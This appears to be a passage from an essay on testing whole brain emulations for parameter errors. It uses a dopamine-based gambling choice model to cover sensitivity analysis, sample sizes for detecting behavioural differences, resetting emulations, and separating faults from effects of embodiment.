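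We can estimate how the error in the first row would affect dopamine levels and receptor occupancy, but not how it would affect gambling. In Véronneau-Veilleux and colleagues' model, halving the transporters' top speed would raise background dopamine from 20 to 47 nanomolar (nM) if release stayed the same. Occupancy of D2 receptors would rise from 67% to 82%, but nobody knows what value of D that corresponds to. Even the direction of the effect on gambling is uncertain, since levodopa has made some people gamble less.

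A drug that blocks half of the working transporters would make this error easier to detect. Background dopamine would rise from 20 to 47 nM in the original, but from 47 to 135 nM in the emulation, because its remaining transporters would be close to their limit.

The simulation software can introduce errors too. Linssen and Koene note that if its time steps are too large, neurons fire in artificial synchrony. In dopamine neurons, this could turn steady background firing into bursts, which might act like prediction errors even though nothing surprising had happened.

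### Finding the errors that matter most

Builders of a brain emulation can't measure everything precisely, so they need to know where precision matters. They can find out through sensitivity analysis, which involves changing a model's parameters and recording how much its output changes. The simplest version changes one parameter at a time, but it can miss how errors reinforce or cancel each other.

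In the gambling example, let g and n be the strengths of the go and no-go pathways relative to the original. With β = 1 and D = 0, the Act value of the risky option exceeds that of the safe one by

0.5g − 0.45n

| Error | Difference in Act | Chance of the risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Go pathway 50% too strong | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| No-go pathway 50% too weak | 0.275 | 0.57 |
| Go 50% too strong and no-go 50% too weak | 0.525 | 0.63 |
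| Both pathways 50% too strong | 0.075 | 0.52 |

Opposite errors in the two pathways have the same effect as raising D to 0.5, while equal errors nearly cancel. For this choice, builders should therefore worry more about the ratio between the pathways than their overall strength.

No single choice can reveal every combination of errors. If the go pathway is 50% too strong and the no-go pathway is 56% too strong, the two errors cancel and choices on the gamble look normal. A choice between options that differ by 0.5 in G and have the same N would reveal these errors, because the chance of choosing the better option would rise from 0.62 to 0.68.

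For a full emulation, researchers could build a grid called J, with a row for each test choice and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in the chance of that choice when the parameter rises by 1%. If e lists the percentage errors in the parameters, then for small errors

change in choices ≈ J × e

A standard method called singular value decomposition then ranks combinations of errors by how much they change the choices. Large errors can behave differently from small ones, so researchers would need to repeat the analysis from several starting points. They would also have to test many combinations, since 1,000 parameters form nearly 500,000 pairs.

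Which parameter builders should measure better depends on both how sensitive the model is to it and how uncertain its value is. Suppose a 1% error in one parameter shifts the probability of a choice by 0.5 percentage points, and builders know the parameter to within 2%. The error could then shift the probability by about 1 point. If a 1% error in another parameter shifts the probability by only 0.1 points, but builders know that parameter only to within 50%, the error could shift the probability by 5 points. Builders should measure the second parameter better, even though the model is less sensitive to it.

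Researchers have begun related work on models built from wiring maps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the performance of a model of the fly's visual system depended strongly on labelling synapses correctly as excitatory or inhibitory. *ApproxBrain* (2026) discusses studies that remove neurons until a model no longer produces a particular behaviour. Such a search usually finds one small circuit that works, but doesn't show how performance declines as the circuit shrinks.

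The paper also distinguishes deleting a neuron from holding its activity fixed, which could be an important difference for a dopamine neuron. Deleting it would remove both its background signal and its bursts, while holding it at its usual rate would remove only the bursts. Neither change closely resembles a receptor count that is 30% too low, so removal studies are only a rough guide to the errors in the table.

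### How many choices would reveal an error?

Suppose that an error raises the chance of the risky choice from 0.51 to 0.63. If p and q are the two probabilities, the number of choices needed from both the original and the emulation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the unrounded probabilities, 0.5125 and 0.6283, n is about 280. At ten seconds per choice, each of them would need about 47 minutes.

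This applies to one kind of choice. Testing 20 kinds while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each, which raises n to about 540. The formula also assumes the choices are independent, which is unlikely if the person gets bored or remembers earlier gambles.

Failing to find a difference between two agents wouldn't prove that they match. With 280 choices from each, the test would miss a true difference of 5 percentage points nearly four times out of five. Testers would need about 1,700 choices from each to have an 80% chance of showing that two identical agents agree to within 5 points.

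### Resetting and retesting

Builders could save an emulation's state, test it and restore it as often as they liked. They could not restore the original person this way, and a destructive scan would end that person's testing. The table shows how many choices the original person would have to make for a test to detect the same change from 0.51 to 0.63.

| Choices from the emulation | Choices from the original |
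|---|---|
| 280 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 170 |
| Unlimited | 145 |

Retesting the emulation without limit only halves the number of gambles needed from the original. If the original left a record of 100 gambles, no amount of testing the emulation could reliably detect a difference between the two of less than about 14 percentage points.

Resetting the emulation before each choice removes practice effects that the original still has, which could create a false difference between them. The original makes its 145th choice after 144 others, while the emulation makes every choice as if it were the first. For a fair comparison, the emulation should face the same sequence as the original and be reset only at the end. Testers could run the emulation through the session a thousand times and check whether the original's single session falls within the emulation's usual range. The simulated noise would have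 to vary between sessions, or the emulation would make the same choices every time.

Resets are more useful for finding causes. Testers could restore the same state twice, changing one parameter in the second run and keeping the simulated noise identical. In the gambling model, raising D from 0 to 0.5 would change the choice in 12% of pairs of runs, always towards the gamble, and about 70 pairs would be enough to detect this. A whole brain might lose much of this advantage, because small differences between runs can grow until the noise no longer affects both runs in the same way. If the emulation is a person, he should have a say in whether he is reset, since each reset would erase what he had just experienced.

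Testers also have to decide how much difference is acceptable. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Sandberg and Bostrom to tolerate deviations smaller than the brain's variation between repeated trials. This works for random differences but is too lenient for lasting ones. If the original's chance of gambling varied between 0.45 and 0.57 from day to day, an emulation that stayed at 0.57 would pass every daily test but gamble more than the original over a year.

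### A faulty brain or a new life?

An emulation with correct parameters might still choose differently because of its body or situation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two views of how much the body matters. The first is that hormones and metabolism help determine temperament and drives, so a faithful emulation may need a close copy of the original body. The second is that an adequate virtual body is enough, because people can lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. But people who lose a limb still have hormones and get hungry, so their experience is weak evidence of how motivation would change without those signals.

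The pattern of changed choices can help identify the cause.

| Cause | Which choices change? | What would remove the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine balance too high | Gambles and effort, for many kinds of reward | Correcting the dopamine system |
| No hunger | Mainly choices about food | Simulated signals from the body |
| Emulation runs at twice normal speed | Choices about delays in the outside world | Matching delays in the emulation's own time |
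| Emulation has a backup | Mainly risks to life | Learning that there is no backup |
| New experiences since the scan | Choices related to those experiences | A reset to the original state |

The third row could easily be mistaken for a serotonin fault. At twice normal speed, Ben would experience each outside delay as twice its real length, which would lower his apparent γ. Testers could reduce such effects by having the original make the same choices in virtual reality before the scan and running the emulation at normal speed.

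Linssen and Koene expect needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, and they suggest running the first tests immediately, before new experiences accumulate. Those tests would miss a slow fault, such as a wrong homeostatic target. By the time its effects appeared, Ben's new experiences might have changed him too.

Running two copies would help separate these causes. Builders could correct the suspect target in one copy, then give both copies identical bodies, information and experiences for several weeks. If only the uncorrected copy became apathetic, the target would be the likely cause. If both did, the builders should look for another fault, or consider whether Ben had good reason to lose interest in his new life.
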